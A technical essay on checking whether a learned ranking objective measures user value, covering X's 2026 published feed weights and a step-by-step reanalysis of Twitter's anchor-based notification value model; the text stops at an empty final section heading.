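# Validating a learned ranking objective on a live social platform, before and after launch

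## What is deployed and what has to be checked

A recommender system is the software that picks which items a person sees on a social platform, both in the main feed and in phone notifications. It chooses items using a score, and the rule for computing that score is the system's objective. Most platforms build the objective from engagement, which means recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, likes and time spent.

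An alternative is to estimate from the same logs how likely a user is to value an item, and to rank by that estimate. "Value" here means whatever the designers have in mind when they call a recommendation worth showing. Nobody can observe it directly, so an estimate of it needs a kind of checking that a count of clicks does not. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) describes the best documented attempt, on Twitter (now X).

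### From predictions to a ranked feed

X publishes much of the code behind its main feed, called For You, which makes it a convenient specimen. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk through the release of August 2026, follows a single request. The system first collects a few thousand candidate posts, some from accounts that the user follows and some from strangers. A model called Phoenix then makes about sixty separate predictions for each candidate: how likely this user is to like it, reply to it, copy its link, mute its author or report it, how many seconds they will look at it, and so on. A formula multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the products:

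score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The 50 best candidates go forward and the user gets 35 of them. The other 15 are spares, because a later visibility check removes some posts.

The predictions in the formula (the p's) come from a model trained on past behaviour, while the weights (the w's) are constants that someone wrote into a configuration file. The weights determine how much a reply counts relative to a like.

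### What X's formula rewards in 2026

Twitter first opened its code in March 2023. According to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*, the weights of that period included roughly −369 for a report and +75 for a reply that the post's author engages with. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted one update to the file soon after publication and said that platforms tweak such weights frequently. Researchers complained that an early 2026 release was of little use for understanding how X works now, as reported in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

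The release of 13 August 2026 was much fuller. According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article on a Russian security news site, X added the working weights and the code with which it trains and serves Phoenix. X still keeps back the systems that use its Grok model to predict whether a post breaks the rules, as Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports. The main weights were these, with the figure for viewing time from *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and the rest from Antipov's list:

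| Predicted behaviour | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Reply, quote, or share by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Ordinary share | 2 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Like | 0.5 |
| Clicking through to the post | 0.4 |
| Clicking an outside link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Each second of viewing | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| "Not interested" | −43.2 |
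| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Report | −234 |

The weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will take an action, not a count of what other people have done. X's developers added a note saying so on 14 August. Social Media Today, for one, wrongly presented the weights as points per action, and a mistaken claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Antipov relays the developers' explanation that the negative weights are large because a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. So although its weight is 468 times as large, the report term subtracts, on average, less than half of what the like term adds.

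To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking post A, a 1% chance of replying to it and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. Those three terms add up to 0.05 + 0.05 − 0.023, or about 0.077. Post B is more contentious, with a 4% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 0.03% chance of a report. It scores 0.02 + 0.20 − 0.070, or about 0.150, so it ranks well above A even though the user is less than half as likely to like it and three times as likely to report it.

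Readers therefore cannot infer X's idea of a good post directly from the table, because each weight combines how much the designers care about an action with how rare the action is, and the published file does not separate the two.

The score is also only part of the policy, the rule that decides which items go to whom. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* lists five adjustments made after the sum. One compresses negative totals into a narrow band at the bottom. Another can lift one little-seen post by a small author to around slot 15 or 16. Another reduces the scores of repeat posts by the same author (the second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on down to a floor of 25%). Posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow keep 75% of their score, and a last step reorders posts for variety. All five adjustments would still affect what people see if a better objective replaced the current one.

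X has kept changing the weights. The latest release with a detailed public analysis dates from after 24 November 2026, and that analysis, *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, is by a single X user, Mick, working with an AI model. He puts the weight of a like at 0.708 and that of "not interested" at −55.72. The "not interested" weight had four earlier values since August, starting at −43.2 and growing more negative, but the penalty has shrunk from about 86 times the weight of a like to about 79 times. Mick also describes labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. X says that predicted replies to a post with the reply label no longer count towards its rank. Mick cannot confirm that this rule is live because one switch is missing from the public code.

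xAI's *x algorithm*, the company's own description of the repository, calls X's final score in 2026 a weighted combination of predicted engagement, and the published weights support this. Apart from corrections like the reply label, the terms in the sum predict something the user will do, and none of those listed predicts whether the user will be glad to have seen the post.

### Where behaviour and value come apart

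The standard example is someone who tends to reply to posts that infuriate them. Their predicted reply probability will be high for the next infuriating post, and a weight of 5 on that prediction moves the post up the feed. In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, the blogger thezvi (2026) complains as a user that the system predicts whether he will engage rather than whether he will find value, so he has to ration his likes as if they were training data.

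People often click on an item because they cannot yet tell whether it is any good, so a formula that credits every click also credits clicks that don't indicate approval. Twitter's notifications had a "See less often" button, which users could press without opening the notification. Milli and colleagues nevertheless found that users were more likely to press it after clicking or opening the notification, probably because they needed more information before they could judge.

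Even a like can mean something other than approval. Milli and colleagues point out that people favourite a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studied 715 X users. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the researchers surveyed each person on a standard list of 19 basic human values, then scored the posts in that person's Following feed (accounts they chose) and For You feed (posts the algorithm chose) against the same list. The algorithm was more likely to amplify posts into For You when they conflicted with a user's values than when they matched them. The researchers attribute this to engagement, because users were more likely to engage with content they disagreed with.

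That is decent evidence that X's objective differs from what its users say they care about, but weaker evidence about value in the sense that matters here, because a person can be glad to have read a post that clashes with their principles. A designer might well want to show them that post. Michael Bernstein, the study's senior author, also says he does not want feeds that offer only what people already agree with.

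Some platforms have started asking users what they want to see. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) says that Facebook's ranking infers interests from thousands of signals, including likes, comments and viewing, and announces tools that let users write what they want more or less of. Someone still has to decide how much weight to give these requests when they conflict with what the user keeps stopping to view.

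### The Twitter notification project

Milli and Hardt were at Berkeley and Belli at Twitter, where Milli did this work as an intern and Hardt as a paid consultant. They studied the notifications that Twitter's models choose, such as a message that three people you follow have just liked a certain tweet. Most users got fewer than one of these a day. The team treated value as a latent variable, a quantity that can't be observed and has to be inferred from others, and fitted the model to three days of interactions. To link value to the data, they assumed that a user who pressed "See less often" did not value the notification. The fitted model gives the probability that a user valued an item, given everything the user did with it. The team offers this probability as a drop-in replacement for a hand-weighted engagement score.

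Little has been published about what happened next, and it is easy to overstate. Milli and colleagues write that they implemented the approach "on the Twitter platform on millions of users". Their only reported evidence that the estimate measures value is that the relations among behaviours in the model are roughly what one would expect. They say they left out engagement figures deliberately, because if value differs from engagement, those figures cannot settle whether they have measured value. The paper contains no result from an A/B test, the randomised comparison of an old and a new version that platforms routinely run before a change. It also does not describe a period in which Twitter chose notifications by the new score.

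"Implemented" could therefore mean that the team fitted the model to the logs of millions of people, or that millions of people received different notifications as a result. The first reading is safer, because the paper documents the fitting but not a change in notifications. The acknowledgements thank a colleague for help in applying the approach "at scale", which fits either reading.

The reason for leaving out engagement figures is sound, since neither a rise nor a fall in clicks would have shown whether the score tracks value. But live results can also show how the new ranking affects people, such as whether fewer of them turned notifications off or whether they came back less often. The paper doesn't report these effects, and its argument about measurement doesn't justify leaving them out.

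### Two questions that need separate answers

Validation has to check whether the number used for ranking measures value, and whether ranking by it has the effects its designers predict. A system can pass either check and fail the other.

Viewing time is likely an example of a poor measure that still produces the effects its designers want. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that Musk has announced one model that better predicts how long people will look at a post and another that finds posts people read to the end. It also reports a chart of rising daily use, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* cautions that the figures have not been independently verified and that nothing ties them to the new models. If ranking by predicted viewing time does keep people on X for longer, it will have done what its designers said it would.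 Viewing time would still be a bad measure of value, because a heated argument can hold a reader as long as a useful explanation can.

A system can also work badly even when the measurement behind it is accurate. Suppose a score perfectly identifies which notifications a user valued. If the platform sends everything that scores well, the user might welcome each notification but switch them all off after the tenth in a day. Forecasting can also be a problem. The Twitter estimate uses what people did after a notification arrived, but a system choosing which notifications to send has to predict that estimate for items nobody has opened yet. The prediction can be poor even if the estimate is excellent.

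### Five kinds of evidence

For the question about measurement, Milli and colleagues borrow from psychology, which has long had to measure things like intelligence that nobody can see. Its term is validity: the degree to which evidence supports reading a measurement as the thing it is supposed to measure. The handbook they follow is the 2014 edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, from three American professional bodies, which distinguishes five kinds of evidence. Carried over to a ranking system, they amount to this:

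- Content: whether the behaviours that the platform records cover enough of what the designers mean by value. If it logs nothing but clicks, no modelling will make up for that.
- Cognitive processes: whether users do things for the reasons the model assumes, which takes interviews and other user research to find out.
- Internal structure: whether the behaviours relate to estimated value, and to each other, as theory says they should. A retweet ought to be stronger evidence than a click.
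- Relations with other variables: whether the score predicts, for example, what users say in surveys about the content they value, and whether it stays clear of things it should not track, such as the sex or race of an item's author.
- Consequences: what happens once the platform ranks by the score, for instance whether more users complain or leave.

Milli and colleagues present only internal-structure evidence for Twitter. For the other kinds, they explain what a platform could examine, and they call validation an ongoing process.

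Evidence from consequences bears on both questions. Milli and colleagues give the example of a mathematics test that sorts students into beginner and advanced classes in the hope that everyone will do better. If the students do not do better, they say, that may be reason to reassess the test. But the test could have measured ability well and the beginners could have had a bad teacher. Similarly, a platform that sees complaints rise after launch knows that something has gone wrong, but it needs the other four kinds of evidence to judge whether the fault lies in the score or in how the system used it.

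## How the Twitter objective was estimated from three days of logs

Developers normally train a predictor on examples labelled with the right answer. Twitter's logs had many examples but no labels, because they didn't record whether a user had valued a notification. To estimate value without labels, Milli and colleagues used a diagram of how the logged behaviours depend on one another, one behaviour whose meaning they assumed, and a few numbers they set by hand. The rest of the estimate is arithmetic, and working through it shows which parts of the result come from users and which come from the assumptions.

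### The variables and the graph

The variable V (value) equals 1 if the user valued the notification and 0 if they did not. A notification barely worth a glance therefore counts the same as one that led to a new job.

Every logged behaviour is also a yes-or-no variable. The anchor, A, equals 1 if the user pressed "See less often", and B is the list of all the other behaviours. The team converted durations using thresholds, with separate variables for whether a user lingered on the tweet for more than 6, 12 and 20 seconds, and another for whether their active minutes in the app afterwards passed a threshold.

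Twitter sent each notification both to the home screen of the user's phone and to a notifications tab inside the app. Users could open it from the home screen, or see it in the tab and click on it there. Either way they reached the tweet, and could then like, retweet, quote or reply to it, follow its link, or watch its video. They could also turn off push notifications altogether at any point. Because an opt-out isn't tied to a single notification, the team attributed it to every algorithmic notification the user had seen within a day of opting out, usually one or two.

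In this notation the team's target, the probability of value given all the behaviours, is P(V=1 | A, B).

The estimate relied on a Bayesian network, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly. If an arrow runs from clicking to replying, clicking is a "parent" of replying and replying is its "child". The missing arrows matter most, because they mean that once a variable's parents are known, the other variables upstream of it or off to the side give no further information about it. The modeller can therefore calculate the probability of any combination of behaviours by multiplying together the probability of each variable given its parents.

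In the Twitter network, value has an arrow to every behaviour except seeing the notification in the tab, which Milli and colleagues treat as random because people visit the tab for many reasons. Clicks and opens are parents of behaviours such as likes and retweets, since a user has to reach the tweet first. "See less often" has four parents: value, seeing the notification in the tab, clicking and opening. The last two reflect the finding that users press the button more often after they have looked.

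### What the anchor has to satisfy

Milli and colleagues make three assumptions about the anchor.

**Value-sensitivity.** The anchor carries information about value whatever else the user did. For every combination b of the other behaviours,

P(A=1 | B=b, V=1) ≠ P(A=1 | B=b, V=0)

If valued and unvalued notifications drew presses at the same rate in some situation, the presses would be useless there.

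The team assumes that the press has no children, meaning that no other behaviour depends on it, because strong explicit feedback is usually the last thing a user does with an item.

**One-sided independence** is the assumption that a press means the same thing whether or not the user had seen the notification in the tab, clicked on it or opened it. The argument for this is that people give this kind of feedback only when they are sure.

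Each added assumption reduces what the team has to know in advance. With value-sensitivity alone, they would need the chance of a press for valued and unvalued notifications in every combination of the other 14 behaviours, up to 16,384 in all (many of them impossible in practice). If nothing depends on the press, they need it only for the eight combinations of the anchor's parents, which are seen, clicked and opened. One-sided independence then lets them calculate these chances from quantities that are easier to guess or estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that the inputs then leave exactly one possible value for P(V=1 | A, B), a property statisticians call identification. That value is correct only if the inputs and the assumptions are.

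The assumption that matters most in practice comes from combining "no children" with the graph. Since likes and replies are neither parents nor children of the press, the model treats two unvalued notifications with the same seen, clicked and opened status as equally likely to lead to a press, even if the user liked one and ignored the other. Under this assumption, someone who clicked and replied angrily is as likely to press the button as someone who clicked and left. The proof cannot establish whether users behave this way.

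One-sided independence holds automatically on Twitter because the team assumed that nobody ever presses "See less often" on something they value. If that is true overall, it is true in every status. The independence assumption would matter for a platform that allowed for some accidental presses.

Milli and colleagues name an earlier use of anchors in medicine as the closest to their own. In *Clinical Tagging with Joint Probabilistic Models*, Halpern, Horng and Sontag (2016) used anchors to infer emergency patients' conditions from hospital records without paying doctors to label thousands of charts. Each anchor was a sign that points to one condition, such as a medication or a phrase in the notes, and it had to depend only on the true condition. The Twitter version is more permissive because it lets the chance of a press vary with what the user has seen and clicked.

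### The four inputs

The team assumed that users never value a notification when they press "See less often" on it, so P(V=1 | A=1) = 0. The method also allows a small positive probability.

Milli and colleagues set the overall share of valued notifications, P(V=1), to 0.5 rather than estimating it. They say the choice only scales the final score and so does not matter greatly.

The frequencies of the behaviours, alone and in combination, come straight from the three days of logs.

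The hardest input is how often valued and unvalued notifications end up in each status. Call the status W, so that a particular w might be "seen in the tab, clicked, not opened from the home screen". The team needed P(W=w | V), and since V is hidden they couldn't count it. Instead they compared two sets of past notifications, one that Twitter had sent at random and one that its algorithm had chosen. Suppose a share r of the random notifications were valued and a share c of the algorithmic ones. Then

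P_random(w) = r · P(w | V=1) + (1 − r) · P(w | V=0)

P_algorithmic(w) = c · P(w | V=1) + (1 − c) · P(w | V=0)

The left-hand sides can be counted. Given r and c, that leaves two equations with two unknowns. The team set r to 0 and c to 0.5, which makes the solution very simple:

P(w | V=0) = P_random(w)

P(w | V=1) = 2 · P_algorithmic(w) − P_random(w)

If users click 4% of random notifications and 10% of algorithmic ones, the model's estimated click rates are 4% for notifications they don't value and 16% for those they do.

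Taken literally, r = 0 means that no user valued any notification Twitter sent at random, which can't be quite true. The comparison also assumes that people respond to a valued notification the same way whether chance or an algorithm picked it, and likewise for an unvalued one. Milli and colleagues point out that this can fail if the algorithm has historically been optimized for clicks, because people may then click its choices more often for reasons unrelated to value. They call the comparison a heuristic that gives a rough estimate and needs care.

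### What the equations amount to

Milli and colleagues do the calculation with matrices, using one small table of press probabilities for each status. With Twitter's inputs, the calculation reduces to a division. They don't write the result in this form, but it follows from their equations.

Start with the presses. Since nobody presses the button on something they value, every press in the logs belongs to an unvalued notification. Next, find the number of unvalued notifications in each status. Half of all notifications are unvalued by assumption, and their statuses are distributed like those of the random notifications, so

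P(W=w, V=0) = 0.5 · P_random(w)

Dividing the presses by the unvalued notifications gives the chance that a user who doesn't value a notification says so:

a(w) = P(A=1, W=w) / P(W=w, V=0)

Now take any other behaviour X, such as a like. Among unvalued notifications of the same status, the press is independent of the like. The unvalued likes should therefore draw presses at the rate a(w), just as the other unvalued notifications do:

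P(X=1, W=w, A=1) = a(w) · P(X=1, W=w, V=0)

The left-hand side can be counted and a(w) is known, so dividing one by the other gives the unvalued likes. Adding these up over all statuses, taking them as a share of all likes and subtracting from one leaves the valued share:

P(V=1 | X=1) = 1 − [ Σ_w P(X=1, W=w, A=1) / a(w) ] / P(X=1)

The learned value of a behaviour is therefore one minus a rescaled "See less often" rate. If a behaviour occurs in only one status, the formula simplifies to 1 − P(A=1 | X=1) / a(w). A behaviour that never coincides with a press of "See less often" gets a value of 1, however rare the behaviour is.

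The division is a special case of a known correction for measurement error. Pearl (2012), in *On Measurement Bias in Causal Inference*, shows how to recover the frequencies of a hidden yes-or-no variable from a noisy stand-in that can err in both directions, if both error rates are known. On Twitter, one error is pressing the button on a valued notification, whose probability the team set to zero. The other is not pressing it on an unvalued notification, which has probability 1 − a(w). Substituting these rates into Pearl's formula gives the division above.

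Pearl's correction requires the stand-in's error rates to be known. *Identifying Causal Effects With Proxy Variables of an Unmeasured Confounder* (2016) notes that the matrix method cannot be used in routine situations where those rates are unknown. Twitter's team did not observe a(w) but constructed it from the two assumed shares and the random notifications. Pearl mentions that the error rates can also come from measuring the hidden variable directly in a subsample. For Twitter, that would have meant asking some users whether they valued a notification and checking how many of those who said no had pressed the button.

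### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose Twitter sends 1,000,000 notifications. Users see all of them in the tab and click on 100,000. Nobody opens any from the home screen, so each notification's status is either "seen" or "seen and clicked".

By assumption, 500,000 of the notifications are unvalued. Users clicked 4% of notifications in the random sample, and applying that rate to the 500,000 gives 20,000 unvalued clicks. Users pressed "See less often" on 400 of the clicked notifications. All 400 presses must come from the 20,000, so a(click) = 400 / 20,000 = 2%. This is the share of clicked but unvalued notifications on which users press "See less often", so each press represents 50 such notifications.

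Suppose also that every like, reply and opt-out follows a click. Then:

| Behaviour | Notifications | Presses | Press rate | Implied unvalued (presses ÷ 0.02) | Learned value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 100,000 | 400 | 0.4% | 20,000 | 0.80 |
| Like | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 500 | 0.95 |
| Reply | 2,000 | 4 | 0.2% | 200 | 0.90 |
| Opt-out | 500 | 12 | 2.4% | 600 | −0.20 |

Such an estimate can depend on very few people. Four presses determine the value of 2,000 replies, and a fifth would have lowered it from 0.90 to 0.875. Pearl warns that although correcting for a noisy measurement can remove the bias, the result varies more from sample to sample as the measurement gets noisier. Twitter had millions of users, which helps a great deal with common behaviours but less with rare ones.

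Of the 900,000 notifications that nobody clicked, the model counts 480,000 as unvalued and the other 420,000 as valued, even though the users did nothing with them. That might be right, since a person can be glad to have read a notification without clicking it. But the 420,000 figure comes from the assumption that half of all notifications are valued, and nothing those users did supports it.

### How much the presses contribute

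The value of a click in the table has an odd property. It doesn't depend on the presses. The 400 presses determine a(click), and dividing the same 400 by a(click) returns the 20,000 unvalued clicks that went into it. With 40 presses, or 4,000, the answer would still be 0.80. For a click the formula collapses to

P(V=1 | Click=1) = 1 − 0.5 · (click rate of random notifications) / (overall click rate)

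which here is 1 − 0.5 × 4% / 10%. The same cancellation happens for opens.

For clicks and opens, the anchor meant to define value drops out of the estimate, leaving only a comparison of how often people click when Twitter's algorithm selects what to show and when the selection is random. If the old algorithm was good at attracting clicks, clicks look valuable, which is a real problem for a method meant to separate value from engagement. Milli and colleagues warn about this weakness when they describe the comparison, and it affects these two behaviours more than any other because their estimates rest on nothing else.

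By contrast, the behaviours that follow a click in the example (likes, replies and opt-outs) all share the same a(click), so their press rates alone determine their order. Likes rank above replies because people who liked a tweet pressed the button half as often as people who replied. The 4% click rate and the assumed shares affect the size of the gaps but not the order. Because the presses come from users, there is a much stronger case that the team learned this order from the data.

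In the formula, the assumed overall share of unvalued notifications only scales the probability that a notification is not valued. If the team had assumed that a quarter of notifications were unvalued instead of half, every such probability would halve. Their order would stay the same, and so would a ranking that uses only the order. But the 0.95 for likes depends partly on the assumption, so it is not a direct measurement of the share of likes that are valued.

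### Combining several behaviours

The objective has to account for users who do several things at once. The team could in principle count presses for every combination of actions, but most combinations are too rare, so the network multiplies instead.

If no arrow connects likes and replies, the model treats them as independent once value and status are known. Of the 20,000 unvalued clicks in the example, 2.5% lead to a like and 1% to a reply, so about 5 should lead to both. Of the 80,000 valued clicks, about 11.9% lead to a like and 2.25% to a reply, so about 214 should lead to both. The probability that a user valued a notification they both liked and replied to is then 214 out of 219, or about 0.98, which is higher than for either behaviour alone.

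Direct counting would have worked poorly here because five unvalued notifications at a press rate of 2% produce only 0.1 presses on average. The logs would usually contain none, and the formula would then return exactly 1. The network gives a more sensible estimate because it uses the much larger separate counts for likes and for replies.

The multiplication relies on another independence assumption, which fails for people who like and reply to nearly everything. For them, a reply adds little information beyond the like, but the multiplication still counts it as new evidence. Adding arrows to the graph can account for known dependencies of this sort, but someone has to identify them first.

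### Labels on only one side

Problems with this structure also occur in other fields. *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) surveys cases where the data label only some members of one class and nothing else. One of its examples is medical records, where a diabetes diagnosis means that a patient has the disease, but the lack of one doesn't mean the patient is healthy, because many people with diabetes are never diagnosed.

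On Twitter, a press confirms that a notification belongs to the class "not valued". Notifications without a press are a mixture of ones people valued and ones they didn't value but didn't bother to complain about. In the simplest version of this problem, every member of the class has the same chance c of being labelled. For that version, Bekker and Davis give the standard result that the probability of belonging to the class equals the probability of being labelled divided by c. The Twitter formula is the same, except that a(w) replaces c.

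The constant chance is a strong assumption, and *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) is about how to check it. The Twitter model relaxes it by allowing a different rate for each status, but still requires the rate to be constant within a status, which is the furious-replier assumption again. Bekker and Davis describe many situations where labelling rates vary. For example, whether a sick person visits a doctor depends on how severe the symptoms are and on the person's social and economic position. Modellers can correct for this variation if they understand it, but otherwise they need further assumptions.

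The survey also shows why the random notifications were necessary. Labels alone can't distinguish a large class that is rarely labelled from a small class that is often labelled. A press rate of 0.4% among clicked notifications could mean that 20% were unvalued and one in fifty of those drew a complaint, or that 2% were unvalued and one in five of those did. Bekker and Davis show that knowing the size of the class is enough to calculate the labelling rate, and vice versa. Twitter's team estimated the size of the unvalued class in each status from the random notifications, assuming that nobody valued them.

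### When a probability comes out negative

The opt-outs in the worked example have a value of −0.20, which is impossible for a probability. At a press rate of 2%, 500 opt-outs should produce only about 10 presses even if none were valued, but there were 12. Twelve presses at that rate would require 600 unvalued opt-outs, so the model gives a value of 1 − 600/500 = −0.20.

The excess could be luck with counts this small, but with enough data it would mean that something in the model is wrong. The most likely cause is that presses of "See less often" and opt-outs go together even among unvalued notifications, because a person annoyed enough to turn notifications off is probably also more willing than most to press "See less often". The model assumes that they don't. But an a(click) that is too low, for instance because too many clicks had been counted as unvalued, would also produce a negative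 number, so the number alone isn't enough to identify the cause. Pearl treats a result outside the range from 0 to 1 as a sign that the observed data conflict with the assumed errors or with the structure of the model.

The team's actual fit also gave a slightly negative value for opt-outs. They clamped such results, setting anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. This is reasonable for ranking, since an opt-out should count as very bad either way. But clamping doesn't fix the cause of these results, which could also be shifting other values unnoticed because they stay between 0 and 1.

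Halpern and colleagues had the same problem with the hospital data. They searched for the valid set of probabilities that best explained the counts, instead of inverting the noise table and trimming the result. They then used those probabilities as a starting point for fitting the whole model. As the model got better at predicting the records, it got worse at identifying the conditions, because its hidden variables had come to represent something other than the conditions they were meant to. They fixed this by adding a term to the training objective that favored accurate prediction of the anchors.

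The Twitter fit is less prone to that kind of drift because it solves equations for the hidden variable instead of searching for whatever explains the logs best. Its V will still mean "not the kind of thing that draws presses", as adjusted by the graph and the assumed shares.

Halpern and colleagues could also check their answers. They hid one known condition from each of 5,000 test patients and had the model predict it, using billing codes as the truth (imperfect, as they acknowledge, but good enough to compare methods). The finished model got 68% right, compared with 61% for a version that treated the anchors as true labels and 71% for one trained on the billing codes. So anchors can recover a hidden variable quite well. But that model relied on known error rates, which Twitter's team had to assume, and Twitter's logs contain nothing like the billing codes to check the results against.

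### Notifications that never appeared in the tab

One step in the Twitter fit is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the product, in which users could press "See less often" only in the notifications tab. Someone who opened a notification from the phone's home screen and never saw it in the tab could not press the button.

For those notifications, the chance of a press is zero whether or not the user valued them. Value-sensitivity requires the two chances to differ in every status, so on a plain reading it fails here. In the formula, a(w) and the count of presses among likes are both zero, which leaves zero divided by zero. Milli and colleagues state that value-sensitivity makes their matrices invertible, but the matrix for this status can't be inverted.

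Despite the gap, the value of an open can be estimated without any presses, because the random notifications still show how many unvalued notifications users opened from the home screen. But the logs can't be used to work out how many of those unvalued opens were followed by a like, reply, retweet or any other later action.

The paper does not say how the team handled the undefined terms, and the possible methods lead to different results. If the team used only notifications that users also saw in the tab, the figures may not apply to the rest. If the software treated the undefined terms as zero, it would have counted every like that followed a home-screen open as valued, which would overstate the value of likes. A common numerical substitute for the matrix inverse would have split those likes evenly between valued and unvalued. Push notifications are designed to be read on the home screen,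 so this could affect many notifications.

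## Checks on the logs alone

A platform can test its estimate of value against the logs that produced it before asking users anything or changing what they see. Such tests can show that a result is impossible or implausible, or that it disappears when the analyst changes an assumption or adds another week of data. Milli and colleagues published one such test for Twitter, a comparison of three graphs. Their appendix also gives enough detail for an outsider to work out a few things that the main text leaves out.

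### Three graphs, one set of logs

The simplest graph, known as naive Bayes, makes value the only parent of every behaviour. In this graph, once you know whether a user valued a notification, knowing that they clicked doesn't help you predict whether they replied. The second graph adds the product's requirements, such as having to reach a tweet before liking it. The full graph, which the team adopted, adds arrows from clicking and opening to the "See less often" button.

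The team expected every behaviour except opting out to raise the probability of value above its starting figure of 0.5, and some behaviours, such as likes, to raise it more than others, such as clicks. The table shows the results before clamping. Its last column isn't in the paper and comes from a calculation explained below.

| Behaviour | Naive Bayes | Without arrows from click and open to the button | Full graph | Press rate relative to average |
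|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-out | −99.74 | −0.932 | −0.072 | 201 |
| Click | −1.194 | 0.316 | 0.652 | 4.4 |
| Open | −0.366 | 0.442 | 0.685 | 2.7 |
| Many active minutes afterwards | −1.092 | 0.157 | 0.719 | 4.2 |
| Video watch | −0.475 | 0.254 | 0.772 | 3.0 |
| Linger over 6 seconds | −0.525 | 0.264 | 0.802 | 3.1 |
| Link click | −0.302 | 0.320 | 0.836 | 2.6 |
| Reply | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 | 1.3 |
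| Linger over 12 seconds | −0.254 | 0.245 | 0.948 | 2.5 |
| Like | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 | 0.84 |
| Retweet | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 | 0.64 |
| Linger over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 | 2.0 |
| Quote | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

Naive Bayes gives negative numbers for eight of the 13 "probabilities". The second graph gives only one negative number, but eight of the 12 behaviours that should raise the probability of value lower it instead. With the full graph, all 12 raise it.

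The main text of the paper reports the clamped values, in which −99.74 and −0.254 both become 0. Readers of that table can't tell a slight misfit from a severe one, or see that the full graph's one impossible result, −0.072, was originally negative.

### Why a value goes negative

With naive Bayes the arithmetic is short. The team assumed that half of all notifications are unvalued and that only those draw presses, so unvalued notifications must draw presses at twice the average rate. If nothing except value affects the button, a group made up entirely of unvalued notifications would also have twice the average rate, and no group could have a higher one. The formula is

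value = 1 − 0.5 × (press rate after the behaviour) / (overall press rate)

and it falls below zero once the ratio passes 2. Working backwards from the published −1.194, users who clicked on a notification pressed the button about 4.4 times as often as average. For opt-outs the ratio is about 201.

A different assumed share could rescue the click, if no more than 23% of notifications were unvalued. For opt-outs the share would have to be below one in 200, which nobody would believe. So something other than value must link opting out to the button, and the independence assumption is false. (Since no press rate can exceed 100%, a ratio of 201 also means that users pressed the button on at most 0.5% of notifications overall.)

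The full graph's −0.072 is much easier to remove. It means that the model counts 107% of opt-outs as unvalued, which is impossible and shows that something is wrong. If the team had assumed that 54% of all notifications are valued, rather than 50%, the same graph and users would have given about 0.01. A possible value may therefore reflect only a convenient input.

Halpern and colleagues clipped some of the estimates in their hospital model to the valid range. They argued that clipping does no harm in the long run, because with enough data from the assumed model the estimates would fall in that range without it. That is correct, so an estimate that stays outside the range as the data grow is evidence against the model.

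To check whether a result is due to chance or a bad model, an analyst can generate artificial logs from the fitted graph and refit the graph to them. Halpern, Horng and Sontag (2015) did something similar in *Anchored Discrete Factor Analysis*, using questions from the programming site Stack Overflow. On the real questions, some ways of fitting their model did worse than others even with large samples. These differences disappeared on artificial data drawn from a fitted model, so the researchers attributed them to errors in the model's assumptions. Twitter's team could have counted how often artificial logs of the same size gave opt-outs a value as low as −0.072.

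### What the revised graph proves

Milli and colleagues added the last two arrows after the second graph gave implausible answers. They had a good reason, since users do press the button more often after looking. But if designers revise a graph until its results look sensible, those results are only weak evidence that the final graph measures value.

The evidence for clicks and opens is even weaker. As the derivation showed, their values in the full graph depend only on how random notifications compare with the rest, not on the button. The published 0.652 implies that users clicked on random notifications about 70% as often as on notifications in general, and the 0.685 for opens implies about 63%. So Twitter's algorithm was better than chance at attracting clicks, which was not in dispute. Clicks looked valuable because the new arrows removed the presses from the calculation.

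A good fit to the data doesn't reliably identify the right graph either. Medical statisticians face the same problem when they estimate the accuracy of several diagnostic tests without knowing who is really ill. They treat the illness as a latent variable and have to assume which tests tend to err together. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) cites a finding by Albert and Dodd that different assumptions about this can fit the data equally well but give different accuracy estimates. In *Meta-analysis of dichotomous and ordinal tests without a gold standard* (2021), the best-fitting model allowed the tests to depend on each other, and its estimates differed considerably from those of the other models. For Twitter, an obvious fourth candidate graph, given the ratio of 201, would have an arrow from opting out to the button, and it might change the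 value of other behaviors as well as opt-outs.

Part of the order is the same under all three graphs, with quotes above retweets, retweets above likes, and likes above replies. This is only mildly reassuring, because all three fits use the same presses and the naive Bayes order is just the order of the press rates. In *Effect-Level Validation for Causal Discovery in Interactive Telemetry* (2026), a study of cause and effect in usage logs, several search algorithms led to the same set of variables to adjust for, and the paper warns against reading this as independent recovery of the right answer.

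A result that nobody seems to have adjusted the graph to produce is better evidence. When a user opened a notification from the home screen and then spent many active minutes in the app, the model's probability of value is 0.906. After a click in the notifications tab, the probability with the same active minutes is 0.641, slightly lower than for a click alone. Milli and colleagues explain that someone who clicks in the tab was already using the app, so the notification may have had little effect on the time they spent there. This makes sense, but the explanation came after the result. A stricter test would be to write down a dozen such predictions and then check them on days the team had not yet looked at.

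### Twenty seconds of looking

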